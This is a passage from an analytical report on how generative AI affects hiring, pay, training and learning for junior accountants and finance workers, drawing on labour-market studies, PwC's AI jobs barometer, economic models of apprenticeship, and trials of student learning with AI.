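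The results also differ between occupations with many graduates and those with few. Where more than 70% of workers have a degree, probably including accountants and financial analysts, young people's employment fell overall, but only slightly more in the more exposed occupations. Where fewer than 30% have one, probably including bookkeeping clerks, young people's employment did clearly worse in the more exposed occupations, and so did that of workers up to the age of 30. A few years' experience may therefore protect a bookkeeper less than it protects an accountant.

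### Junior jobs at companies that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared companies instead of occupations. They used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements to follow about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to 2025, counting junior and senior staff separately at each firm. They treated a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work or run it. By March 2025, 10,433 companies had done so. These were 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

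From 2015 to 2022, junior employment changed in much the same way at companies that adopted generative AI and at those that didn't. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters was about 9% lower relative to the other companies. Senior employment had been growing faster at the adopters for years and continued to. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a similar drop when they compared juniors with seniors at the same company, which removes the effect of anything that changed hiring at all levels, such as a bad year for sales.

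Most of the decline came from reduced hiring. Juniors at the adopters also became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted. The adopters' job advertisements for juniors became less likely to list AI-exposed tasks, but Hosseini and Lichtinger have found little sign so far that juniors are taking on senior tasks instead.

The fall began in the first quarter of 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers may have stopped recruiting for roles they expected AI to take over. Some of those jobs could come back if the employers were too optimistic about the technology. Alternatively, the companies interested in AI may have been the ones that had hired too many juniors in the boom of 2021 and 2022.

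A second test addresses part of this problem by tracking junior employment before and after the date each adopter first advertised for an AI specialist. Adopters and other companies had similar trends in junior employment for the eight quarters before that date. Adopters' junior employment began to fall about two quarters after it and was 8% lower after eight quarters. A hiring slump that hit every company in early 2023 would not produce this pattern. However, the pattern could still appear if companies hired AI specialists and cut their graduate programmes as part of the same reorganisation.

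These results differ from those in Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found that encouraging chatbot use explained less than a quarter of the fall in young workers' share of exposed jobs. One likely reason is that the studies define adoption differently. An employer that lets its accountants use a chatbot to draft emails would count as an adopter in the Danish study but not in the American one, which counts only companies that pay someone to change how work gets done. The second kind of adoption is more likely to remove whole tasks from a junior's job.

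Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that juniors from mid-ranked universities had the largest relative losses, while those from the most and least prestigious ones lost less. Their study covers all subjects and industries, but this finding is a reason not to judge the market for accounting graduates from the experience of a few well-known business schools.

### Unemployment among recent graduates

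Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase in unemployment among recent graduates in the main US household survey for June, July and August 2026. They compared recent graduates with those of earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. An increase might be expected if employers are hiring fewer beginners. Counting people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the result.

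By contrast, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the Census Bureau, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates in the majors most exposed to AI. The two findings are compatible if the fall is limited to certain majors. If a fifth of graduates had those majors and their employment rate fell by 5 points, the rate for all graduates would fall by 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss.

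The unemployment rate also doesn't measure what kind of work graduates find. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the jobs young people lost in the exposed ones. If a bank hires fewer analysts and a finance graduate who wanted to be one takes a job managing a shop instead, that graduate still counts as employed.

### Graduate intakes and placement

Large accounting firms have cut graduate recruitment or plan to do so. In the UK, graduate intakes fell between 2023 and 2024 by about 30% at KPMG, 18% at Deloitte, 11% at EY and 6% at PwC, according to press reports in 2025. In the United States, Business Insider reported in August 2025 that PwC planned to cut its annual intake of new associates by about a third, from 3,242 in 2025 to 2,197 in 2028. The firm gave AI as one reason, along with low staff turnover and its use of service centres abroad.

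Similar figures for banks are harder to find. In April 2024 The New York Times reported that people inside large investment banks had suggested, during internal debate, hiring up to two thirds fewer junior analysts. That figure does not show how many analysts the banks later hired.

Yet according to US reports in April 2026, nearly all new accounting graduates were finding jobs. This can be true even with smaller intakes, partly because a placement rate depends on how many people graduate. If employers hire 900 of 1,000 accounting graduates in one year and 760 of 800 a few years later, the placement rate rises from 90% to 95%, although employers have hired about 16% fewer people. US accounting has long had a shortage of new entrants, so a high placement rate is weak evidence that firms want as many juniors as before.

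The Big Four are also only part of the market. PwC's planned reduction is about 1,000 people a year, less than 1% of the annual openings the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects for accountants and auditors. Many of those openings require experience, but smaller firms, companies and government offices could hire the graduates PwC turns away. Those graduates would still be worse off if the large firms offered better training or a faster route to senior jobs.

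Large US accounting firms often make offers to interns a year or more before they graduate, so many of those who finished in spring 2026 would have had offers before the latest cuts. PwC's plan runs to 2028, so its full effect would appear in later graduating classes. The British cuts also have little bearing on US placement rates. British firms recruit trainees from many degree subjects, so some of the people who miss out when KPMG takes fewer trainees studied subjects other than accounting, such as history or physics.

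Placement rates would be more useful if universities also published how many students graduated and how many of them took jobs in accounting. Graduates who join an audit team, process invoices or sell software may all count as placed, but only those on the audit team have the kind of junior job that leads to a partnership.

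## Which skills employers ask for and pay for

The fifth premise is that beginners' skills, and the degrees that certify them, have lost value. A fall in hiring would not prove this, because employers could hire fewer beginners and still value the skills of those they hire as much as before, or more. Job advertisements are one way to test it, since they show what employers ask for and sometimes what they offer to pay.

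Reports on AI skills often combine three kinds of demand. Employers want people who can build AI systems, such as an engineer who trains a bank's fraud detector. They also want accountants and analysts who can use AI, such as by having an AI agent match payments and then checking the result. And if AI takes over routine work, employers may want more judgement and client skills, because the remaining work includes uncertain estimates and difficult conversations. An accounting student can learn to use AI tools fairly quickly, but building AI usually takes a different degree, and judgement takes years of practice. The high pay of machine-learning engineers is therefore a poor guide to what an accountant would gain from a short course on AI.

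### How researchers count skills

Much of the research uses data from Lightcast, a company that collects online job advertisements from about 65,000 sources, removes duplicates and labels the skills each advertisement mentions. Its list has more than 30,000 skills, of which 279 relate to AI or machine learning. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2025) counts an advertisement as an AI job if it mentions at least one of those 279 skills.

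This method does not separate builders from users. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), which also uses Lightcast data, notes that employers may mention generative AI because they require the skill or because the job happens to involve the tools.

Advertisements are also an imperfect record of what employers need. Research cited by Castaneda and colleagues suggests that employers raise their requirements when workers are plentiful. A company that used to get 20 applications for an accounting job and now gets 200 might add AI skills to its requirements just to reduce the number of applicants. Some employers also advertise jobs they have little intention of filling, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI may encourage this. The counts can be too low as well as too high, because a firm that trains its existing accountants to use AI may never mention it in an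 advertisement.

Some employers may mention AI mainly to look modern. CFO Dive quotes a Texas construction company that wanted a finance chief for a business "leveraging advanced tools, including AI, to drive insight, accuracy, and speed". The phrase doesn't show which tools the company used, or whether it used any. A health technology company was more specific, asking for a senior accountant who would find and introduce improvements such as automation and "AI-enabled solutions". A simple search for "AI" would count both advertisements equally.

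### Demand for AI skills in finance

Despite these weaknesses, the growth is too large to dismiss. Eisfeldt and Schubert found that the share of finance and insurance job ads asking for AI skills roughly tripled between ChatGPT's release and mid-2024. The share mentioning generative AI or language models rose from zero to about 1%.

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), an analysis of more than a billion job advertisements, found that the share of financial services advertisements worldwide asking for AI skills rose from 3.4% in 2024 to 5.4% in 2025. The share rose because advertisements for AI jobs grew by 77.4% while all advertisements in the sector grew by 12.8%, not because other hiring fell. In 2023, however, when all advertisements in the sector fell by 32.8%, those for AI jobs fell by 39.7%.

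Employers across the US economy, not just in finance, are asking for more AI skills. In Castaneda and colleagues' sample of about ten million US job advertisements, AI jobs rose from 1–1.5% of all advertisements before ChatGPT to nearly 3.5% by the end of 2025.

Most of this demand in finance is for people who can use AI. PwC classified 88% of AI-related roles in financial services in 2025 as user roles, which need basic knowledge of AI or the ability to apply it, and 12% as developer roles. Individual employers may want a different mix. PwC's US chief executive said in 2026 that the firm was hiring fewer junior accountants and consultants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants and accountants*).

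### What accounting advertisements mention

The best available figures for accountants come from Datarails, a software company that analysed just over 5,000 US advertisements for four finance jobs. The table shows the share of advertisements that mentioned AI or machine-learning skills. It combines results from WICPA's *Demand grows for AI skills in accounting roles* (2026) and CFO Brew's *Why AI skills are becoming a must-have in accounting roles* (2026).

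| Job | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 18% | 30% |
| Financial planning and analysis | 33% | 43% |
| Chief financial officer | 27% | 27% |
| All finance jobs studied | 25% | 31% |

Datarails sells AI software to finance departments, so it benefits if accountants believe they need AI skills. Its sample may also be too small to measure monthly changes well. If the advertisements were spread evenly over the four jobs and the 13 months, each month would have fewer than 100 for accountants, and chance could barely produce a rise from 18% to 30%. The rise would be much more convincing if most of the advertisements came from the two Januaries.

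The 30% share for accountants is far higher than PwC's 5.4% for financial services, but the two are not directly comparable. PwC's figure covers every job in the sector, including bank tellers and call centre staff. Datarails looked only at professional finance jobs, and may also have counted vaguer mentions of AI than Lightcast does.

The Datarails figures show what employers have added to their advertisements, but not which older skills they now mention less often. PwC's net skill change measure adds up the changes in how often advertisements for an occupation mention each skill, counting increases and decreases alike. In PwC's example, one skill goes from 50 to 65 mentions per 100 advertisements and another goes from 30 to 25, so the net skill change is 0.15 + 0.05, or 0.20. Financial services had one of the highest scores of any sector between 2019 and 2025, but a high score doesn't show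 whether employers now ask less often for experience with, say, bank reconciliations.

Some indirect evidence suggests that employers want less of the older work. US companies that sought AI specialists for their accounting advertised fewer accounting jobs. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, companies that adopted generative AI became less likely to list AI-exposed tasks in their junior advertisements. Neither finding shows which accounting skills are losing value. A skill can also disappear from advertisements because employers take it for granted, as most now do with email skills.

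### What PwC's 42% figure means

PwC's barometer divides AI-exposed occupations into two groups. In "professionalised" occupations, such as recruiters, AI takes over simpler tasks and leaves people with the expert ones. In "democratised" occupations, such as accounting clerks, AI takes over the expert tasks. The barometer's most widely repeated pay figure, 42%, is neither a gap in pay nor a premium for AI skills, although the summary of Stan's article calls it a "pay gap".

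Between 2021 and 2025, average advertised pay grew by 37% in the professionalised group and 26% in the democratised group. The 42% figure comes from dividing one growth rate by the other (37 ÷ 26 = 1.42). If both groups had started with the same pay, the professionalised group would now earn about 9% more (1.37 ÷ 1.26 = 1.09).

The comparison supports Autor and Thompson's argument that the kind of task AI takes over matters for pay. But average advertised pay also rises when employers advertise more senior jobs, and part of the period covered came before ChatGPT. The comparison also cannot show whether an accounting clerk would earn more by learning to use AI, because PwC puts all accounting clerks in the democratised group whether they use it or not.

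PwC's estimate of the premium for AI skills is higher than 42%. Advertisements that mention an AI skill offer 62% more pay on average across all sectors and 53% more in financial services. PwC presents this as the difference between similar workers, such as two lawyers, only one of whom has AI skills. However, it compares average pay in all the AI advertisements in a sector with average pay in all the others, so it does not compare people in the same occupation. PwC acknowledges that the estimates do not control for education, experience or location.

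A bank's job advertisements could show a pay gap of this size even if the bank paid nothing extra for AI skills. Suppose it pays clerks $45,000 and analysts $100,000, whether or not they can use AI. Among its advertisements that don't mention AI, 80% are for clerks and 20% for analysts, so the average pay is $56,000. Among those that mention it, 25% are for clerks and 75% for analysts, so the average is $86,250. The advertisements that mention AI offer 54% more on average, but a clerk who learned to use AI would still earn $45,000.

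The differences between sectors suggest that something similar affects PwC's figures. The premium is highest in consumer markets, at 118%. If that sector's AI advertisements are mostly for data specialists at head office and many of the others are for shop staff, most of the gap comes from the difference between those jobs. The employer and the location can also distort the comparison. A large New York bank probably mentions AI in its advertisements more often than a small-town lender, and would pay an analyst more whether or not the job involved AI.

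PwC also calculated premiums of 50% for financial services roles that use AI and 78% for those that develop it. The 50% figure is more relevant to accountants and analysts, but it has the same weaknesses.

PwC sells consulting on AI, and in its barometer it advises business leaders to invest in AI agents. This commercial interest is a reason to check how PwC arrived at its headline findings, but not a good reason to reject its counts of job advertisements.

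### Comparisons of more similar jobs

Castaneda and colleagues found that the US pay premium for AI skills had reached almost 30% by the end of 2025, after adjusting for industry, education, experience, state and date. That is about half of PwC's average, though that average covers many countries. The US premium was volatile before ChatGPT's release and has risen steadily since.

Even 30% is probably more than an accountant would gain by learning to use AI. The estimate includes engineers who build AI systems, and it does not compare jobs with the same title or at the same employer. Only about 36% of the advertisements state pay, and the pay offered may differ from what the new employee receives. Advertisements asking for AI skills were also more likely to offer remote work and parental leave. Employers may be adding these benefits to attract scarce specialists, or those who ask for AI skills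 may tend to offer better jobs in general.

Castaneda and colleagues also review other estimates. One study put the pay premium for AI skills at about 23%, more than the premium for a master's degree. Research on the UK found a premium of around 9% for AI and cybersecurity skills, and 5.8% for digital skills among people in the same role. An earlier US study found a significant premium even when it compared jobs at the same company or with the same title. It was published in 2021, so it mostly concerns the specialists who built older systems. These studies cover different skills, years and countries, but they suggest that a bookkeeper or auditor should expect a much smaller premium than the 53% PwC reports for financial services.

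Even people with the same job title can differ in ways that job advertisements and surveys do not record. For example, Danish workers who used chatbots earned more than those who did not, but they already earned more before ChatGPT was released.

An experiment can avoid this problem by giving AI skills to otherwise identical applicants. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) reports one in which 1,725 people with hiring experience in the UK and the United States compared computer-generated CVs. The researchers varied whether a CV mentioned AI skills and who had certified them, such as a university or a company. AI skills improved applicants' chances of an interview. They helped most in technical jobs, and software engineers with an online certificate had up to a 72% chance of being chosen. The other jobs were administrative and creative, so the results may not apply to accountants. The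 participants were also choosing between invented applicants, and an interview may not lead to higher pay.

Any pay premium for simply knowing how to use AI may not last. If a short course raised an analyst's pay by 30%, most analysts would take it, and employers would soon have little reason to pay extra for a skill that nearly every applicant had. AI skills could then become like spreadsheet skills, which accountants need to get hired but which add little to their salary. An accountant who can also tell when the software has misread a lease would be harder to replace.

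### Judgement and client skills

Demand for judgement is harder to count than demand for AI skills, because employers have always asked for people who communicate well and make sound decisions. Hiring for skills in AI governance and model risk, which people need to supervise AI, rose by 81% in a year, according to an analysis by the labour-market data company Draup, reported by CIO Dive. Model risk is the danger that errors in a model will lead to bad decisions, such as lending to people who can't repay. Auditors and risk analysts already know how to test controls and document their findings, so AI could create work for them in this area.

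PwC also scored tasks added to the O*NET database between 2022 and 2025 from 0 to 1 to estimate how much they depend on human abilities such as empathy and creativity. New tasks averaged 0.47 in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI and 0.19 in the least exposed quarter. PwC's summary says that the most exposed jobs are adding such tasks 2.5 times faster, but that figure compares average scores, not how quickly tasks were added. It also leaves out the tasks those jobs already had, even though financial advisers, for example, already needed more empathy than window cleaners long before ChatGPT.

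PwC reports that in the occupations most exposed to AI, 52% of the skills new to US entry-level advertisements were ones that employers used to ask only of experienced staff, such as stakeholder management, compared with 7% in the least exposed occupations. Within the most exposed group, advertisements for "seniorised" entry-level jobs, those that had added such skills, grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025, while advertisements for other entry-level jobs fell by 10%.

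Part of this result could come from how PwC defines a new skill, so it does not establish that graduates with senior skills are safe. A skill counts as new to an occupation if entry-level advertisements mentioned it no more than five times in 2019 and more than ten times in 2025. Suppose 1% of advertisements for a job mention mentorship in both years. If the number of advertisements grows from 500 to 1,200, mentions rise from 5 to 12 and mentorship counts as a new skill. If the number falls from 1,200 to 500, mentorship does not count as new. Growing occupations are therefore more likely to look seniorised even when employers ask for the same skills as before.

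Employers may also ask juniors for senior skills without expecting to get them, which would help explain why Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign of juniors taking on senior tasks. Sisodia describes a smaller change, in which a junior banker spends less time writing a first draft and more time checking facts, reconciling numbers and making the document defensible. This work takes some judgement, but much less than managing a client relationship.

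### Codified and tacit knowledge

Payroll records show whom employers hire and keep, which is another sign of the kinds of knowledge they value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave each occupation a codified score and a tacit score. The codified score depends mainly on required education, but it also includes O*NET ratings for knowledge and activities that people usually learn in class, such as mathematics, law and analysing data. The tacit score combines the experience and training an occupation requires with ratings for things people learn through practice, such as resolving conflicts, coaching others and mechanical knowledge.

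After an adjustment for the share of workers with a degree, only the link between tacit knowledge and faster job growth for experienced workers remained statistically significant. The link between codified knowledge and slower job growth for young workers was no longer significant.

That loss is difficult to interpret because the codified score largely measures education, so adjusting for degrees removes much of the difference under study. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of AI from that of a weak market for graduates. A better test would compare occupations that require similar education but rely on written rules to different extents, such as auditing and physiotherapy.

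The result for experienced workers is stronger, but it may have little to do with accounting or finance. The tacit score counts an electrician's mechanical knowledge as well as an audit partner's ability to judge a client's excuses, so growth in the skilled trades could produce much of the pattern. The scores also describe whole occupations, although people in the same occupation use different mixes of the two kinds of knowledge. A first-year auditor relies mostly on the standards and the firm's manual, while a manager with ten years' experience also draws on having seen many clients. To find out whether AI has made that experience more valuable, researchers would need to compare changes in pay and job prospects for both kinds of auditor at firms that use AI heavily and at firms that don't.

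## How students and trainees learn when AI can do the practice work

Audit juniors learn judgement by preparing routine files. Clients pay for this work, so a firm can afford to train someone who might later leave. If AI prepares the files, the firm loses the income that covered the training, but it will still need managers in five or ten years. It may hope to hire managers trained by its rivals, but if every firm does this, too few will be trained.

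This matters for the fifth premise, that beginners' skills and degrees lose value. An accounting degree is valuable partly because it leads to training. If firms stop offering that training, the degree will be worth less over a career, even if starting salaries don't fall.

### Why firms train people who may leave

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to pay for skills an employee can take to a competitor. *The AI Becker problem*, a post by the economist Luis Garicano on the blog Silicon Continent, explains that professional firms got round this by having juniors earn money for the firm while they learned, so the firm recovered its costs before they could leave. In Garicano's example, a law firm bills a first-year associate's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour.

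Suppose an audit firm pays a junior $70,000 a year and spends $30,000 of its seniors' time teaching and correcting the junior. If clients pay $110,000 for the junior's work, the firm makes $10,000 and loses nothing if the junior then leaves. If AI takes over half the work and clients stop paying for that half, the junior brings in $55,000 and the firm loses $45,000 a year. The firm can recover this only if the junior stays on after training for less than a competitor would pay, or fills the free hours with other work that clients will pay for.

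### When an apprenticeship still pays

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, use a mathematical model to examine when this bargain still holds. In the model, a trainee who knows less than the AI has nothing to offer the firm, but a fully trained person can produce more with AI's help. The outcome depends on the "expertise leverage ratio", which is the output of a fully trained person using AI divided by the output of AI alone. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI.

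A simplified version of the bargain, with invented figures, shows where *e* comes from. A fully trained accountant produces work worth $150,000 a year. A trainee receives no pay, but can leave at any time and earn whatever their work is worth. Everyone discounts future income at 20% a year. A trainee with *t* years of training left will stay only if earning $150,000 a year after training is worth at least as much as leaving now. To keep the trainee, the firm must teach slowly enough that the trainee's work is worth no more than $150,000 × *e*^(−0.2*t*) a year.

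If training lasts *T* years, the trainee starts at $150,000 × *e*^(−0.2*T*). Output then grows at the same rate as everyone discounts the future, so each year of training has the same present value to the firm. Its total gain is:

gain = *T* × $150,000 × *e*^(−0.2*T*)

Longer training gives the firm more years of work, but the trainee starts out less productive. The firm gains most when training lasts five years, with the trainee starting out producing $150,000 ÷ *e*, or about $55,000.

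If AI alone can produce work worth $40,000, a trainee who starts at $55,000 is still worth employing and the five-year plan still works. If it can produce work worth $75,000, the firm must teach the trainee enough at the start to reach that level. Going from $75,000 to $150,000 then takes only about three and a half years, so the firm gets less work in return for its teaching.

| Trained accountant's output ÷ AI's output alone | Length of training | Firm's gain from one trainee |
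|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 5.0 years | $276,000 |
| 2 | 3.5 years | $260,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 years | $203,000 |
| 1.25 | 1.1 years | $134,000 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 years | $65,000 |

The gain falls slowly at first, so a ratio slightly below *e* does little harm, but a ratio close to 1 is dangerous. If it costs $100,000 to recruit a trainee and get them started, this firm would still train people at a ratio of 1.25 but not at 1.1. Garicano (2025) also warns in *AI and the Future of Talent* that apprenticeships are most likely to collapse where onboarding is expensive.

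The ratio would be hard to measure in accounting. The law requires a licensed person to sign an audit, so AI alone cannot sell one, but a first-year junior can't sign one either. It is more useful to compare a file prepared by AI alone with one that an experienced senior has prepared with AI. If the partner has to redo much of the AI's file, the ratio is high and juniors are still worth training. The ratio falls as AI agents improve, unless experienced staff become more productive at the same pace.

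### Who juniors learn from

AI could also damage training without reducing the number of trainees. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which each expert needs *N* tasks done. Machines do *I* of them and novices do the rest, so each expert who takes on novices trains *N* − *I* of them, and they later become as skilled as their mentor. The best experts each train several novices, while the weakest train none. Output therefore grows each period by the factor (*N* − *I*)^*θ*, where *θ* is higher if exceptionally skilled experts are more common, so growth slows as machines do more of the tasks.

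Ide illustrates this with an economy in which each expert trains 1.7 novices until automation cuts the number to 1.2. With the other values Ide uses, including machines that are twice as productive as novices, output immediately rises by 68%. But growth per period falls from about 30% to 10%. After three periods, output is about where it would have been without the new technology, and from then on it is lower. These values are illustrative, not estimates for any real industry.

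Every novice in the example still has a job. But the best experts need fewer novices, so some work for less skilled experts, learn less, and later have less to teach. Novices would pay to learn from the best, but they have no savings and can't borrow the money because a bank can't seize their skills as collateral. At most, they can offer to work for free, and AI has made that work less valuable. Ide suggests that this limit on what novices can pay helps explain why top firms have so many more applicants than places. Fewer than 1% of applicants get internships at JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs.

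The result reverses if technology creates enough new work for novices, or lets the best experts run many more projects. If AI halves the number of juniors on each audit but a partner can oversee three times as many audits, the partner trains 50% more juniors. A partner who spends most of their time reviewing juniors' work is unlikely to take on that many audits, because AI frees little of that time.

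There is little direct evidence for Ide's mechanism. Nobody has yet tracked where the juniors displaced by AI go, though Ide cites press reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. There is better evidence that a first job can have lasting effects. Paul Oyer found that economists who graduated into a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and produced less research later. Researchers could run a similar test in accounting by following the graduates who end up elsewhere because of PwC's planned cuts to its graduate intake.

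In the main model, Ide also assumes that all routine tasks teach equally well. But a junior may learn a lot from comparing invoices with the ledger in the first week and very little by the tenth. If AI took over only the repetition, juniors would lose less training than the model implies, but the firm would still lose the income.

### Other ways to train juniors

A firm could replace the lost practice with simulations. An instructor can put a false invoice, a missing contract and an implausible explanation into one afternoon's exercise, while a junior on real audits might wait a year to see all three. Simulations may solve the learning problem, but they make training even harder to fund because no client pays for them.

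Moving juniors to real cases sooner helps with both, because clients pay for the harder work. A trainee might sit in on client meetings in the first year and draft the difficult memo in the second. This works only if trainees can learn to judge a file without first preparing many themselves. Juniors tend to accept questionable AI suggestions, which gives some reason to doubt that they can.

Trainees could also pay for their own training through lower wages. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes a version in which they accept lower pay for an extended period after they qualify. In the earlier example, a junior who costs the firm $45,000 a year for three years would owe $135,000, or $27,000 a year for five years. A competitor could offer the full market salary, so the firm would need a contract that made leaving expensive. Governments can pay instead. Garicano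 mentions a Singaporean scheme that refunds up to 90% of wage costs while employees receive certified training.

Luis Rayo, Garicano's co-author, would rather universities prepared graduates to add more than AI does from their first day at work. If they succeeded, degrees could become more valuable, because students would learn at university some of what firms used to teach. A course that taught only knowledge already available from AI would lose value.

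### Do students learn when they use AI?

Whether universities can do this depends on how much students learn when AI is available. Some experiments measure this by marking the work students produce with AI. Others take the AI away and test what students can do alone, which is better evidence of what they have learned. The two methods often give different results.

OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 students that researchers at Bocconi University ran with the company. Students with ChatGPT handed in better and more coherent assignments. Better work is useful to an employer who will also provide ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that the students understood more.

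Homework scores can be misleading when students use generative AI. According to PPC Land, David Stromberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. Generative AI raised their homework scores by 18% and cut the time they spent on assignments by about a third, but their scores in closed-book exams fell by 20%.

The closest evidence for accounting comes from a compulsory introductory course. *Generative AI Usage and Exam Performance* (2024) used detection software to identify students whose essays were written with generative AI, then compared their final exam scores with those of other students. The AI users scored 6.71 points lower out of 100, after adjustments for other differences. The average score was 45.39 and the pass mark was 41, so an average student who lost that many points would fail. But students chose whether to use AI, and those who were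 already struggling may have been more likely to use it. Detection software also makes mistakes, so some students may have been misclassified.

Randomised studies in related subjects disagree. *Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes* (2025) reports that students of operations research, a mathematical subject often taught in business schools, knew less when allowed to use AI than those barred from it, and relied on it too much. 190researchblog's *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes an experiment in which Mira Fischer, Holger Rau and Rainer Michael Rilke had 334 university students prepare for an economics exam, with money at stake, using either a textbook alone or a textbook and a GPT-4 tutor. Students with access to the tutor learned more, and it did not lead them to read less.

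### An experiment with a fixed amount of time

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) report one of the more informative trials. They gave each of 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as blockchain, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. All the students then took a test without AI, and a week later they took another and wrote a second essay, again without it.

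| Measure | Without AI access | Effect of AI access |
|---|---|---|
| First essay, written with AI allowed | – | +0.34 standard deviations |
| Test straight afterwards, no AI | 56.3% | +7.2 points |
| Test a week later, no AI | 50.0% | +3.9 points |
| Essay a week later, no AI | – | +0.24 standard deviations |

The first test had only five questions, so a gain of 7.2 points is about one more correct answer for every three students with AI access. But the results are all in the same direction, and the improvement in the second essay cannot come from AI-written text.

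Contractor and Reyes also read the students' ChatGPT conversations. Most users asked it to explain things, and they kept some of their gains. Those who mainly had it write the essay got better marks at first but had lost that advantage a week later. This matches the difference between complementary use and automation at work, but the evidence is weak. About 70% of students with access used AI, and only 9% of those users, roughly seven people, mainly had it write the essay. Students also chose how to use it, so those seven may have been less interested in the topic.

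The fixed time limit matters when applying the result to accounting firms. Students with AI spent less of their 35 minutes writing and more reading and searching for information. Firms buy AI largely to save time, so if a junior finishes a lease memo in one hour instead of four, the manager will probably give them another job. The junior would then learn from the three hours saved only if the firm set some of them aside for study.

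### Evidence from people at work

The few trials that tested workers without AI after they had used it have mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by David Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. That is discouraging for audit firms, because drafting a patent claim and drafting an accounting memo both require judgement about written rules. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study in which software developers who had AI's help learning an unfamiliar programming library did much worse when later tested without it. By contrast, evidence suggests that some customer support agents did learn from their AI assistant.

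Experienced staff may lose skills too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though changes in patients or workload may have contributed. If audit seniors lost skills in the same way, firms would have fewer people able to catch the AI's mistakes, even if they kept all their trained staff.

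### What the wider research supports

Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in education and found 52 that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were randomised or similar studies, but only 32 met the review's standard. Although the review is meant for schools, most of the newer studies involve people beyond school age, and many measure learning in science and computing.

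Students generally learned more when they used AI to explain material or guide practice than when they had it produce the work, but neither use helped consistently. AI tutors designed to make students think were not always better. In one trial, Turkish high-school students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam than those whose AI tutor gave hints and withheld answers. But in a newer trial with 199 US college students, those given the answer and an explanation straight away did better than those given hints first. Walker and colleagues point out that the Turkish tutor relied on guidance from teachers, so the quality of the hints may explain the difference.

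None of the 52 studies establishes a lasting benefit. In the studies where students retained what they had learned, the follow-up tests came between three days and a week later. A trainee accountant has to remember for years how leases work, and apply the rules to contracts that no course has covered.

AI can match human tutors over short periods. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains among students preparing for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test that includes mathematics. But the researchers excluded sessions that students did not complete or put little effort into. The result is therefore more encouraging for motivated candidates studying for a professional exam than for those who would rather have a chatbot do the exercises.

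*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 studies that pooled earlier research on AI in education. All 39 had positive results, but the audit found serious flaws in them, so their positive averages call for caution.

### Degree courses

Universities have changed their courses faster than they have tested the changes. In 2025, Ohio State University announced that all its undergraduates, starting with the class of 2029, would learn to use AI in their own field. At Harvard Business School, 930 introductory accounting students sent a course-specific AI tutor more than 20,000 prompts in one term, according to Sisodia. That average of about 22 prompts each shows that students were willing to use the tutor, but it doesn't measure whether they learned more accounting. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes a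 pilot of a similar tutor, explicitly makes no claim about learning.

Sisodia proposes that finance students first do a task by hand, then repeat it with AI. They would next look for errors the teacher has planted in an AI's answer and defend their reasoning without help. After a delay, they would apply the same idea to a new company. Finding the planted errors is the most promising part, because it is close to what employers now want from juniors. The delayed task would also show whether students can do the work alone. But Sisodia presents this as a design and does not claim that it works better than ordinary teaching.

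### Professional examinations

Professional bodies have the most urgent reason to change, because current AI models can pass their exams. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a UK-based body with more than 500,000 students worldwide, had let candidates sit exams at home since the pandemic. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the ACCA would end this from March 2026, except in special circumstances, because cheating methods were improving faster than its safeguards.

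ACCA's move to in-person supervision makes it much harder to use a chatbot, so a pass should be better evidence of what the candidate knows, though it doesn't show whether employers still need that knowledge. ACCA could estimate how much candidates had cheated by comparing the change in results among those who used to sit the exams at home with the change among those who already used test centres. The CPA and CFA exams take place at test centres, so cheating with AI is less of a threat to them.

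The content of the exams has also changed, though not always because of language models. Since 2024, CPA candidates have taken three core sections and one of three specialist sections, such as information systems, a design the profession approved in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Also in 2024, the CFA Institute began requiring candidates to complete a short practical module on a subject such as financial modelling or Python programming. The module does not count towards the exam mark, so passing the exam does not show that a candidate can build a financial model unaided.

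### Training at accounting firms and banks

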